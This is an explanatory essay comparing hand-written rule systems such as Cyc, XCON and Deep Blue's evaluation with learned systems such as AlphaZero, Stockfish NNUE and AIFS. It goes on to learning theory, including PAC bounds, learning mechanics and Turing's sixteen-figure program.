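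Speed had been a problem from early on. Cyc's staff wanted a logical language as expressive as English, able to represent one person's belief about another's fears, but general reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. They therefore added specialised reasoners, such as one for chains of location (Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States) and one for balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that it had run out of time on over a million queries in a row. They quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

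*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company that built it as "lukewarm", and suggests that its closed, proprietary design may be one reason its approach did not spread. Cyc did find practical uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it looked for a chain of causes that would explain each statistical link between a genetic mutation and a disease. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. One of those steps predicted that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the records.

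The history of a project can show that something is possible. A few hundred rules can match specialists at choosing antibiotics from case notes, and a company can keep thousands of rules in profitable use for years if it is willing to pay for the upkeep. Such histories are weaker evidence for general conclusions, such as that writing down common sense does not work, or that rules work well for narrow tasks. Nobody ran a second Cyc with open access or a different logic, so its disappointing results could be due to its secrecy, its design or the whole idea of hand-written knowledge. XCON's success depended partly on luck, as McDermott acknowledged. His team nearly started with an older line of DEC computers that had more than ten times as many components, and he thought the company would probably never have adopted the program if they had. XCON also had a determined sponsor and addressed a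 problem that was costing DEC money. The closest thing to a comparison is the earlier failure of conventional software at the same task, but different people wrote those programs and knew less about the task.

### Why experts could not simply state what they knew

Builders of expert systems found that getting knowledge from specialists and writing it as rules took longer than almost anything else. They called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. XCON's experts insisted that they had described everything relevant to two subtasks, so McDermott wrote those parts as ordinary code, but the experts had left things out. They seemed able to say what they knew only when they saw the program make a mistake.

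Philosophers had already given reasons to expect difficulty. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. He argued that a person can consult a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting another rule, nobody could ever begin. Ryle therefore held that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it, and pointed out that a wit can make good jokes without being able to give the recipe for them. The argument shows that people can act skilfully without consulting rules, but leaves open whether somebody else could write down rules that would produce the same behaviour.

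Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called skill of this kind tacit knowledge and summed it up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a friend's face among thousands but cannot say how. Polanyi also discussed cyclists, who keep their balance by steering into a fall, turning less sharply the faster they are going. Physicists can state this as an exact formula, but hardly any cyclists know it, and learning it would not help anyone to ride. So knowledge can be tacit for the person who has it even if others can formalise it.

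In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules but experts do not. They thought that with experience, people recognise a situation as similar to ones they have met before and respond without working anything out. On this view, expert systems tend to be merely competent because experts, when asked for their rules, give the ones they learned as beginners. The brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while he played fast games against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan still did better than his opponent. This is decent evidence that strong play does not depend on deliberate calculation, though players may follow rules without being aware of them.

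XCON fits the Dreyfus account only in part. Its experts could not list what they knew in advance, but McDermott reported that after seeing a mistake they could always describe the kind of situation that led to it and what the program should have done. They could apparently put this knowledge into words, but needed a prompt to recall it. MYCIN's score also counts against the claim that rules stop short of expertise. However, configuring computers and choosing antibiotics may be unusually easy to put into words, since people learn both partly from manuals and textbooks, whereas recognising a face is much harder to describe.

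Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, found a way to derive rules without asking experts to explain their skills. In experiments he published with Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie in 1990, people learned to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart, a skill they could not explain. The computer recorded each situation and what the person did in it. A rule-induction program, which looks for short if-then rules that fit a set of examples, then turned the records into rules. These rules balanced the pole more steadily than the people had, because the induction smoothed out momentary lapses. Michie, Claude Sammut and colleagues did the same with a flight simulator in 1992, and the resulting rules could make the simulated plane take off, fly a set course and land.

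So it may still be possible to write down a skill that its owner cannot state. But Michie got his rules by machine learning, so they are formalised knowledge that no person wrote. They describe what somebody did in the recorded situations, though the person may have done it in a different way. Later work found that such rules often failed when conditions differed from those in the recordings, and that the rule sets could be too large and strange for anyone to learn much from.

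### The case for explicit knowledge

Lenat and Marcus made their case in 2023 with a list of 16 things that a trustworthy AI should be able to do, the first of which was to explain itself. With explicit knowledge, they wrote, "the full step-by-step line of reasoning is always available", and an auditor can check the source of every fact and rule in it. They called this "the superpower of machine reasoning". Anyone who rejects a conclusion can trace it back to the wrong premise and correct that premise or add an exception. Their examples of ChatGPT's mistakes, such as failing to work out that Romeo dies during the play, are well out of date. The argument does not depend on them, because a system that answers correctly may still be unable to show where its answer came from.

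Lenat and Marcus also claimed that Cyc's reasoning is "100% logically sound". This is true, but it doesn't guarantee that Cyc's conclusions are true. Cyc can argue that someone watching their daughter's first step is smiling, because people love their children, are happy when those they love accomplish something, and smile when they are happy. Each of these premises is true only by default, and Lenat and Marcus accept that the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. They also say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step added a new premise that held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37 per cent of the time. Real chains reuse premises and include steps that are certain, so this exaggerates the problem, but a long, valid chain can still easily end in a falsehood. In practice, Cyc collects arguments for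 and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them. For example, Fred is a Spaniard, so he probably speaks Spanish at home, but he lives in Vitoria, where in the paper's example most people speak Basque. Cyc prefers the more specific argument, that he speaks Basque.

Tudor and colleagues seek the same benefits from their system, s(CASP), which is much simpler than a system with 1,100 reasoners. It works backwards from a question, much as MYCIN did, and explains its answer by showing the chain of rules it used. If it cannot establish something, it shows the chain that supports the negative answer. They propose that a language model handle conversation by translating between English and logic, while s(CASP) reasons with the rules. The explanation then covers only the logical part, so if the language model mistranslates the question, s(CASP) will give a valid justification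 for the answer to a different question.

XCON, whose builders recorded their experience, shows how interactions between rules can make a large system hard to predict. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, and a patient engineer could read through all of them, but it was much harder to foresee what a new rule would do. When several rules applied at once, XCON generally preferred the most specific, so adding a specific rule could stop a general one from ever being used in some situations, even though nobody had changed the general one. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs might affect each other in ways like this.

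XCON's author, John McDermott, lost track of what it contained when it had only about 750 rules. In 1980 his group rewrote the program, also called R1, partly to make clear "precisely what knowledge R1 had". They cut it to about 500 rules while adding new abilities. Some of the reduction came from a better rule language, but about 150 rules disappeared because they were redundant, too narrow, or did easy things the hard way. McDermott was surprised at how much smaller the new version was, although he had written most of the rules himself and could read any of them.

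So people can follow a single conclusion in a very large rule system, but they cannot keep the whole system in mind, and past a few hundred rules they may not know exactly what it contains. Being able to follow a conclusion is still very useful. An engineer who found a mistake in XCON could trace it to a rule and change the rule, whereas nobody can do this reliably with the weights of a large neural network. Cyc's staff also had software that warned them when a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one. But a large system of explicit rules is still hard to predict, for much the same reason that Turing's machines kept surprising him.

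### Where written rules still run

The technique behind expert systems is still in use, although the term has mostly disappeared. In 2026, software that follows written rules calculates taxes and payrolls, screens prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and stops railway signals from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track. Large suppliers of business software such as SAP and Oracle build rule engines into their products so that companies can write their own policies as rules. Few users of these systems would call them artificial intelligence.

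In most of these tasks, unlike in face recognition, some authority has already decided the right answer. The law sets the rate of income tax, for example, so nobody has to extract it from an expert's tacit knowledge. In the 1980s researchers wrote a large part of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, working mainly from the text of the Act. Some legal terms are vague, though, and Tudor and colleagues describe a version of s(CASP) that models the discretion of judges and officials. Other researchers have used s(CASP) to model aircraft electronics and medical devices. In the avionics work they used the rules to check a design, which is less ambitious than replacing an expert, and found gaps in the written requirements.

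Language models may also make it easier to write knowledge down as rules. Lenat and Marcus suggested having them draft rules for people or other programs to correct, and tried this with GPT-3, already an old model in 2023. They asked it to translate into Cyc's language the question of whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked almost right at first glance, but it represented the date, instead of the person, as touching the object.

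## Comparisons of written and learned systems on the same task

MYCIN and XCON did their jobs well, but nobody trained a learned system on the same cases to see whether it would do better. In a few other fields people have built both kinds, and chess has the longest record. Chess programmers measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player is rated d points above another, the formula predicts that the stronger will score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

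expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means about 64 per cent, and a lead of 200 about 76 per cent.

### Deep Blue's written evaluation

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997. It chose its moves in much the same way as Samuel's checkers program, but its builders used about 8,000 features instead of 38.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes one group of features in detail. For each column of the board, the machine checked whether an enemy pawn stood there, which of four kinds of obstacle a rook would face, whether the rook's own side had a pawn in the way, how many rooks could use the column, and how close it was to the centre. This gives 192 combinations, each with its own value. A further rule gave a rook about half credit for a column blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Because the team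 had written this rule, they could point to it as one they considered critical in the second game against Kasparov.

The team set most of the weights by hand, which was hard with so many features. An automatic check of the weights for pawns that shelter the king showed that the hand-set values were systematically too low. The team raised them before the match, but said afterwards that the tuning was far from complete.

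Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. The team then spent most of its time on the evaluation function, but it also more than doubled the number of chess chips. In 1997 the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. The two matches therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better chess knowledge and how much from speed, and six games is a very small sample.

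### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Twenty years later, the London company DeepMind built a system that played chess without any written chess features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this system, AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, a prediction of the result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search uses p to decide which moves to explore, and averages v over the positions it reaches.

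The parameters θ start at random values. AlphaZero plays millions of games, and gradient descent lowers this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, and π is the share of the search that went to each move. The first term improves the prediction of who will win, the second makes the network's first guess about a move agree with what the search found, and the third keeps the parameters small. The real result of each game corrects AlphaZero's predictions, so it does not need a fixed weight like the one Samuel gave to the lead in pieces.

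AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish 8, a free program whose volunteer developers had written its evaluation by hand and tuned it partly by machine. AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training, during which DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed more than two years. The trained program then played Stockfish 100 times and did not lose.

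Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, and it had little memory for the number of processor threads it was running. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match under ordinary tournament time limits. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported this match in *AlphaZero*, along with further wins against a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. McGourty (2018) reported in *AlphaZero really is that good* that AlphaZero won even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

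| Comparison | Games | Won, drawn, lost by the learned system | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero v Stockfish 8, 2017 | 100 | 28, 72, 0 | about 100 |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish 8, 2018 | 1,000 | 155, 839, 6 | about 52 |
| Stockfish with learned v hand-written evaluation, 2020 | 60,000 | 24,193, 27,264, 8,543 | about 93 |

AlphaZero was clearly the stronger player, though its lead halved in the longer match. Because the matches compared whole systems, its wins could reflect its learned evaluation, its search, its hardware or any combination of them. AlphaZero used a different kind of search, which examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it ran on chips with no exact equivalent among the processors Stockfish used.

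Programs with hand-written evaluations had not reached their limit either. Stockfish 11, which still used one, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. In October 2019 Stockfish regained the main computer championship by beating a relative of Leela, the neural-network program that had won the previous season. Ratings from different opponents do not transfer exactly, but 150 points is much more than AlphaZero's lead in the long match. The same AlphaZero might well have lost if the match had been held two years later.

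### Stockfish changes its evaluation

The comparison in the third row of the table is much closer to a controlled experiment. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers kept their search and changed only the evaluation, replacing the written chess concepts with a small neural network called NNUE that runs on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the new version scored 63 per cent against the old one in 60,000 fast games, even though the slower network roughly halved the number of positions the program could examine.

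The size of the advantage depended on the conditions. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports on a 600-game tournament run by the website Chess.com, in which Leela finished with three more wins than losses, Stockfish with the network broke even, and Stockfish 11 had three more losses than wins. These differences are too small to mean much. Very strong programs with plenty of computing power draw most of their games, which can hide a real difference in quality.

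The network learned from the hand-written evaluation it replaced. The developers trained it to reproduce the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions, and at first those searches relied on that evaluation. Samuel's program had adjusted its weights using its own look-ahead in roughly the same way. Later developers used billions of positions that Leela and Stockfish had scored.

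Stockfish kept the written evaluation for three more years, mainly for positions where one side was so far ahead that speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers deleted it in July 2023. *Remove classical evaluation* explains that it made up about a quarter of the code and that removing it lost only around 2 Elo points, as measured in three tests of 100,000 games each. A passage from the project's wiki, quoted on the chess site Lichess in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, put the written evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network, so a program relying on it would score less than 20 per cent against one using the network.

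In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user accepted that the network was stronger but argued that the old evaluation was better for people, because its parts corresponded to ideas in books on chess strategy. The user said a student could see where human understanding ended and something "inhuman" took over. Elo ratings do not measure this benefit to students.

The developers had hoped to get ideas for new network inputs from the old code, but wrote in 2023 that this had not happened. Chess knowledge returned with Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, which gave the network extra inputs showing which pieces are under threat. It was up to 46 Elo points stronger than its predecessor. Stockfish 19 removed some redundant threat inputs and added others describing pairs of pawns, and gained up to 44 more points. Better search and training also contributed to both gains.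 People still choose some of the network's inputs, and training determines how much they count, which is how Samuel had divided the work.

### Go without human games

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go programmers had no written evaluation of comparable quality to replace, so the knowledge had to come from learning. The interesting comparison in Go is between programs that learn from people and programs that learn without them.

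DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human experts' moves and then from games against itself. It also used features designed by people and judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. The next year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, designed features or quick playouts. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

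This result alone does not show that learning from human games had limited the earlier program, because DeepMind had also changed the network and the search. Silver and colleagues ran two better tests. They trained a second network, with the same layout as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human experts' moves. This network was stronger at the start and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. They also played a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, against AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning method but began with human games and kept the designed features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11.

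Human experts' moves were evidently a poor target for a program that could become stronger than the experts. AlphaGo Zero replaced human examples with a very large supply of its own, so it did not learn from less data. Its first version played 4.9 million games against itself, choosing each move after 1,600 simulated lines of play. What it learned overlapped with human knowledge, but it learned it in an odd order. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later tended to play new variations of them. Only much later in its training did it learn "ladders", a kind of long capturing sequence that beginners learn early.

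David Silver, who led the work, said AlphaGo Zero showed that algorithms matter much more than large amounts of data or computation. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* supported this by comparing AlphaGo Zero's 4 processors with its predecessor's 48. The programs used those chips in matches, but training took far more, including 64 graphics processors just to adjust the network.

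Another experiment in the paper better supports Silver's point about algorithms. The team trained four network designs on the same set of games. Switching to a newer layout taken from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. People made both changes, and neither contains advice on playing Go.

### Speech, images and weather

Outside games, the learned systems often replaced other learned systems. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples, with five guesses for each picture. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, later known as AlexNet, missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, while the runner-up missed it 26.2 per cent of the time. The runner-up had also learned to classify pictures, but from measurements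 of edges and textures that people had designed. So the contest was a test of whether people or training should choose the features, and training won easily. (Extra training images accounted for about one point of the gap.)

In speech recognition, the result of a comparison can depend on how much training data each system had. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues at several companies reported results on recorded telephone conversations. After training on 309 hours of speech, the established statistical method got 27.4 per cent of words wrong and a neural network got 18.5 per cent wrong. But the older method's error rate fell to 18.6 per cent when it was trained on more than 2,000 hours.

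Weather forecasting has much stronger written knowledge. The equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture are well-tested physics, and forecasters have spent decades turning them into programs. On 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned model, AIFS, beside its physics model. ECMWF (2025) reported at the time that AIFS was better on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy for each forecast. In July it added a version that produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF said in a later newsletter that both learned versions beat their physics counterparts on most measures, at the surface and higher up.

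The physics model still has some advantages. It works on a grid of about 9 km, compared with about 25 km for the single-forecast AIFS, according to ECMWF, so it can represent coasts, mountains and small storms in more detail. It is also better at forecasting unprecedented weather, since its equations apply whether or not anything similar has been recorded. In 2025 Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately than leading learned models, which tended to underestimate these extremes. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a learned model needs past examples by removing all the strongest tropical cyclones from its training data. The model then failed to forecast storms of that strength, although it could do so if the training data included similar storms from another ocean.

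The physics model is also improving, so any lead a learned model has is over a particular version of it. In *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, ECMWF reported a 10 per cent cut in the errors of its physics-based ensemble for temperature and wind near the ground, and expected further gains from an upgrade in May 2026.

But the two systems are not fully independent. Pinnington (2026) explained in *introduction to Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP)* that AIFS learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. A physics-based system also prepares the starting conditions for AIFS's daily forecasts. ECMWF researchers are trying to forecast directly from observations, which would test how well learning works without this help. They have also added written knowledge to AIFS in the form of physical limits, such as a rule that rainfall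 cannot be negative. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reported that the model's rain forecasts improved substantially after this change.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from contests like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". His explanation was that the available computing power hardly changes during any one project, so adding knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, he argued, computation becomes far cheaper, and search and learning can make use of it in a way that hand-written rules cannot. Sutton added that building in our own ideas of how we think can make programs too complicated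 to benefit from the extra computation.

Sutton's cases were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In chess he cited Deep Blue, whose enormous search beat programs that tried to capture human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue also had 8,000 features, most of them set by hand. Stockfish's later history is better evidence for his argument, because its developers held the search constant and wanted the written evaluation to remain useful.

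Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity was still needed, but in different places. People designed the structure of the networks that succeeded at recognising images so that they recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose a network's layout for each kind of problem and collect and label its data. Brooks wanted this work counted in the total cost, and pointed out that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing.

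Gary Marcus, who later made the case for Cyc with Lenat, raised a similar objection in his 2018 paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that DeepMind had overstated how much its programs learned from scratch, because their designers had built in the tree search, the rules of the game and a network suited to a grid.

DeepMind's own lists of what it supplied support Marcus's factual claims, but some of those items mattered very little. When Silver and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's board-shaped description of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, the results were almost identical. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go board can be rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not, yet it beat AlphaGo Zero in 61 per cent of games. The general design mattered much more, as the 1,200 Elo points from better Go networks suggest. Sutton could accept this, since a better network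 or search is a general method. Stockfish's threat inputs and the limits on rainfall in AIFS fit his argument less well, because in both cases knowledge of the subject improved systems that already had a great deal of data.

People still supply knowledge to these systems, as the critics say, but Sutton is mostly right about which kind has lasted. People who improve the systems increasingly need to know about learning, and less about how an expert does the task. A team can therefore build the world's strongest Go player without being able to say why the program chooses one move over another.

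Large language models are an awkward case for the argument because they use huge amounts of computation but first learn almost entirely from text that people wrote. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that this made them partly a way of putting in human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Developers have since moved closer to his approach by adding much more reinforcement learning, as Moonshot AI did with K3.1 Pro. The models still start from human text, though, whereas AlphaGo Zero did better without human games. One likely reason is that a game of Go ends in a clear win or loss that a system can learn from, which most conversations lack.

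The contests between written and learned systems are a selective sample. A task without a clear score is harder to train a system on and harder to hold a contest about, so the record contains few of the tasks where learning would be at its weakest. Every example Sutton used has an agreed score and trials that are easy to repeat. Stockfish's testing network played 25,600 games a minute at its busiest, whereas MYCIN's evaluators had ten cases and could not agree on the right antibiotic. Researchers and money also moved rapidly to neural networks after 2012, and nobody knows how well hand-designed image features would do today if they had received the same attention.

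### AlexNot

One recent program tests how far the neglected approach can get. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles, each showing a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so nobody can write the answers in advance, and each puzzle gives far too few examples for ordinary training.

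Case and Danger (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026) built AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, keeping and varying the most promising candidates. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search towards basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness. A short program that fits all the examples has probably captured the rule, and a person can read it.

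AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger describe this as on par with the top three scores in the 2025 contest. The comparison is generous, since the winner scored about 24 per cent and contestants had to solve private puzzles they could not inspect. Learned systems with bigger budgets score much higher. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent on a different, semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about $13.60 each, nearly 400,000 times AlexNot's cost.

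Neither price includes the earlier work of building the system, which for Gemini was an enormous amount of training and for AlexNot was two people deciding which ideas a puzzle-solver should start with. They could do that because the puzzle-makers deliberately used only concepts that nearly everyone has. Case and Danger do not recommend going back to purely symbolic AI. When they combined AlexNot with the neural system that had won in 2025, the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, which they reported was better than either system alone.

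## What mathematics says about learning without understanding

Elo ratings and forecast errors show that learned systems often do well, but not why anyone should expect a system to handle new cases when nobody knows how it works. Learning theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, explains this for simple learners by counting the rules a learner could have ended up with, without having to examine how any of them works.

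### A guarantee from counting

Suppose a learner chooses from a fixed list H of candidate rules, each of which gives an answer for every possible case, and at least one of which is always right. Let |H| be the number of rules. Someone draws m training cases at random and independently from the same source that will supply future cases. At least one rule will therefore fit all the training data, and the learner picks any rule that does.

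Call a rule bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of cases wrong. A given bad rule has a chance below 1 − ε of being right about one random case, so its chance of being right about all m is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The list contains at most |H| bad rules, and the chance that any of them fits all the data is at most the sum of their separate chances:

|H| × e^(−εm)

To keep this chance down to δ, take logarithms and rearrange:

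m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With this many examples, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of picking a rule whose error rate is at most ε. Computer scientists call such a rule "probably approximately correct". Leslie Valiant introduced the approach in a 1984 paper.

For a list of 2^20 rules, just over a million, with ε and δ both set to 0.01, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61, so m has to be at least 1,847. That many examples are enough to choose from a million rules and be 99 per cent confident that the choice is right at least 99 per cent of the time. Doubling the length of the list adds only about 69 examples. If no rule on the list is perfect, a related bound requires about 96,000 examples for 99 per cent confidence that every rule's error rate in training is within one percentage point of its true error rate.

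The proof gives no information about which rule the learner found. It applies equally to a million readable flowcharts and a million rules that nobody can read, because it uses only the number of rules and how often each one is wrong. Two rules that both meet the guarantee can give different answers in up to 2 per cent of cases, and those may be the cases that matter most.

The guarantee also depends on future cases coming from the same source as past ones. The spam filter's three training messages did not meet this condition. The four possible messages can be sorted into spam and not spam in only 16 ways, so for the same confidence the bound requires 738 messages drawn at random from real mail. Most of them would have contained neither word, and the filter's worst fault would have shown up in training.

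If the list has only one rule, ln|H| is zero and the bound falls to 461 examples. The bound then describes a test of a finished system. If the system gets 461 fresh, randomly drawn cases right in a row, its error rate is very probably below 1 per cent, however large it is and however it works. So people can measure the accuracy of a huge network without understanding it. It is much harder to explain why training should produce a network that passes the test.

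### Why counting fails for large networks

A neural network stored in a computer also comes from a finite list, but an extremely long one. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on 50,000 pictures. At 32 bits per parameter, ln|H| is about 37 million, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 73,000 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The network's error rate on new pictures was between about 11 and 14 per cent, depending on the training settings.

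An experiment by Zhang and colleagues ruled out most attempts to explain learning by a cleverer way of counting what a network can represent. They gave each picture one of the ten labels at random and trained the same network again. It still matched the labels of all 50,000 training pictures, which it could do only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. Any guarantee based only on what the network can represent has to allow for this outcome, so it cannot explain why the same network does well when the labels are true.

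An explanation has to take account of the data, the training procedure or the particular rule that training finds. Some later bounds do this by using compression. If a scheme fixed in advance can compress a trained network to b bits, the network is one of only 2^b possibilities, and the proof needs to cover only those. Researchers have obtained informative guarantees for some networks this way, though compressing a network doesn't make it easier to understand.

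As Simon and colleagues point out, a 1990s theorem shows that no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Deep learning must therefore exploit patterns that real data share. For example, word frequencies follow much the same mathematical law in many languages, and many kinds of images and sounds have similar statistics.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues expect the missing explanation to come from what they call learning mechanics, a theory of how networks change during training. Like much of physics, it would aim for accurate predictions of typical behaviour rather than worst-case guarantees.

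Some very simple networks already allow such predictions. In a linear network, neurons pass on their sums unchanged. The smallest one with two layers multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so overall it multiplies by a = w₁w₂. Suppose the right multiplier is s, the loss is ½(s − a)², and the two weights start out small and equal. If the steps are tiny, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

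While a is close to zero, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, where s is the target. Starting from 0.001, it reaches half its target in about 1.3 units of time when s is 3, and in about 3.5 when s is 1. A larger linear network has several such targets, one for each independent pattern linking its inputs to its outputs. In suitable conditions, it learns the strongest pattern first, then the next, with a long wait before each sudden rise. Ordinary networks also often learn in a similar order, with simple functions before complicated ones.

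The theory has also made large networks easier to tune. The best step size for training usually changes with a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, and finding it by trial and error on a huge model is expensive. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists worked out how to scale the initial weights and step sizes so that a setting tuned on a small model stays close to the best one for a large model. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use.

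Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades, and sceptics take their failure as a sign that there isn't one. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems most worth explaining are recent, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Other critics say the solvable cases are far too primitive to explain large language models. They reply that partial theories are already useful, as with step sizes. This is fair, but it gives little reason to think the partial theories will combine into an account of a whole model.

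Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI working alone will suddenly work out the theory. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. The point about oversight is stronger because it does not rely on a forecast.

They do not expect learning mechanics to reveal what the parts of a network mean. They invite anyone who doubts this to write down a function that tells dogs from cats from a picture's pixels. They leave questions of meaning to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, and they compare learning mechanics to physics.

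### Turing's sixteen-figure program

Turing gave a reason in 1950 to think that a system's behaviour might never reveal its method. He was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. Turing agreed that nobody could write a complete set of rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights. But he thought people might still obey laws of behaviour that they were unaware of, and that no amount of observation could justify concluding that there were none.

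Turing's evidence was a program he had put on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number, and suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time to investigate. At one reply every two seconds, that would produce about 16 billion replies, covering roughly one in 630,000 of the possible numbers.

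The main obstacle is finding the program, not a shortage of data. If each unit of storage holds 40 binary digits, which is a generous allowance, the program is one of at most 2^40,000. The learning bound is then about 2.8 million replies, which the machine could supply in 64 days. Anyone who found a program of that size that agreed with all of those replies could be 99 per cent confident that it would predict at least 99 per cent of the rest. But nobody can search through 2^40,000 programs, and the bound does not include the work of finding one that fits.

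Turing gave no proof that his program was unpredictable, and a modern codebreaker might well have cracked it. In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build functions with the unpredictability he wanted, called pseudorandom functions. Anyone who has a function's short secret key can compute it quickly, but no feasible computation without the key can distinguish its outputs from random numbers, even for someone who chooses the inputs.

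Their construction starts with a generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still looks random. Someone with the key finds the reply to a number by writing the number in binary, applying the generator to the key, and keeping the left half of the result if the first digit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. They then do the same to that half with the next digit, and continue through the last digit. A sixteen-digit decimal number takes 54 rounds. Anyone who could predict the replies could tell them from random numbers, and so could break the generator. Nobody has proved that unbreakable generators exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

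If the assumption holds, a rule can be short and quick to apply but practically impossible to learn from examples. Trained networks are not rules of this kind, because gradient descent is itself a feasible computation and so could not have learned a pseudorandom function from examples either. Turing also let his imaginary investigators see only the replies, whereas people who train a network have all its weights. Given the program, his investigators could have predicted every reply by following its instructions.

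### How hard it is to compute an explanation

People who have a system's weights can calculate rather than guess, but the calculations may take far too long. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to answer particular questions about why a system with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output gave its verdict.

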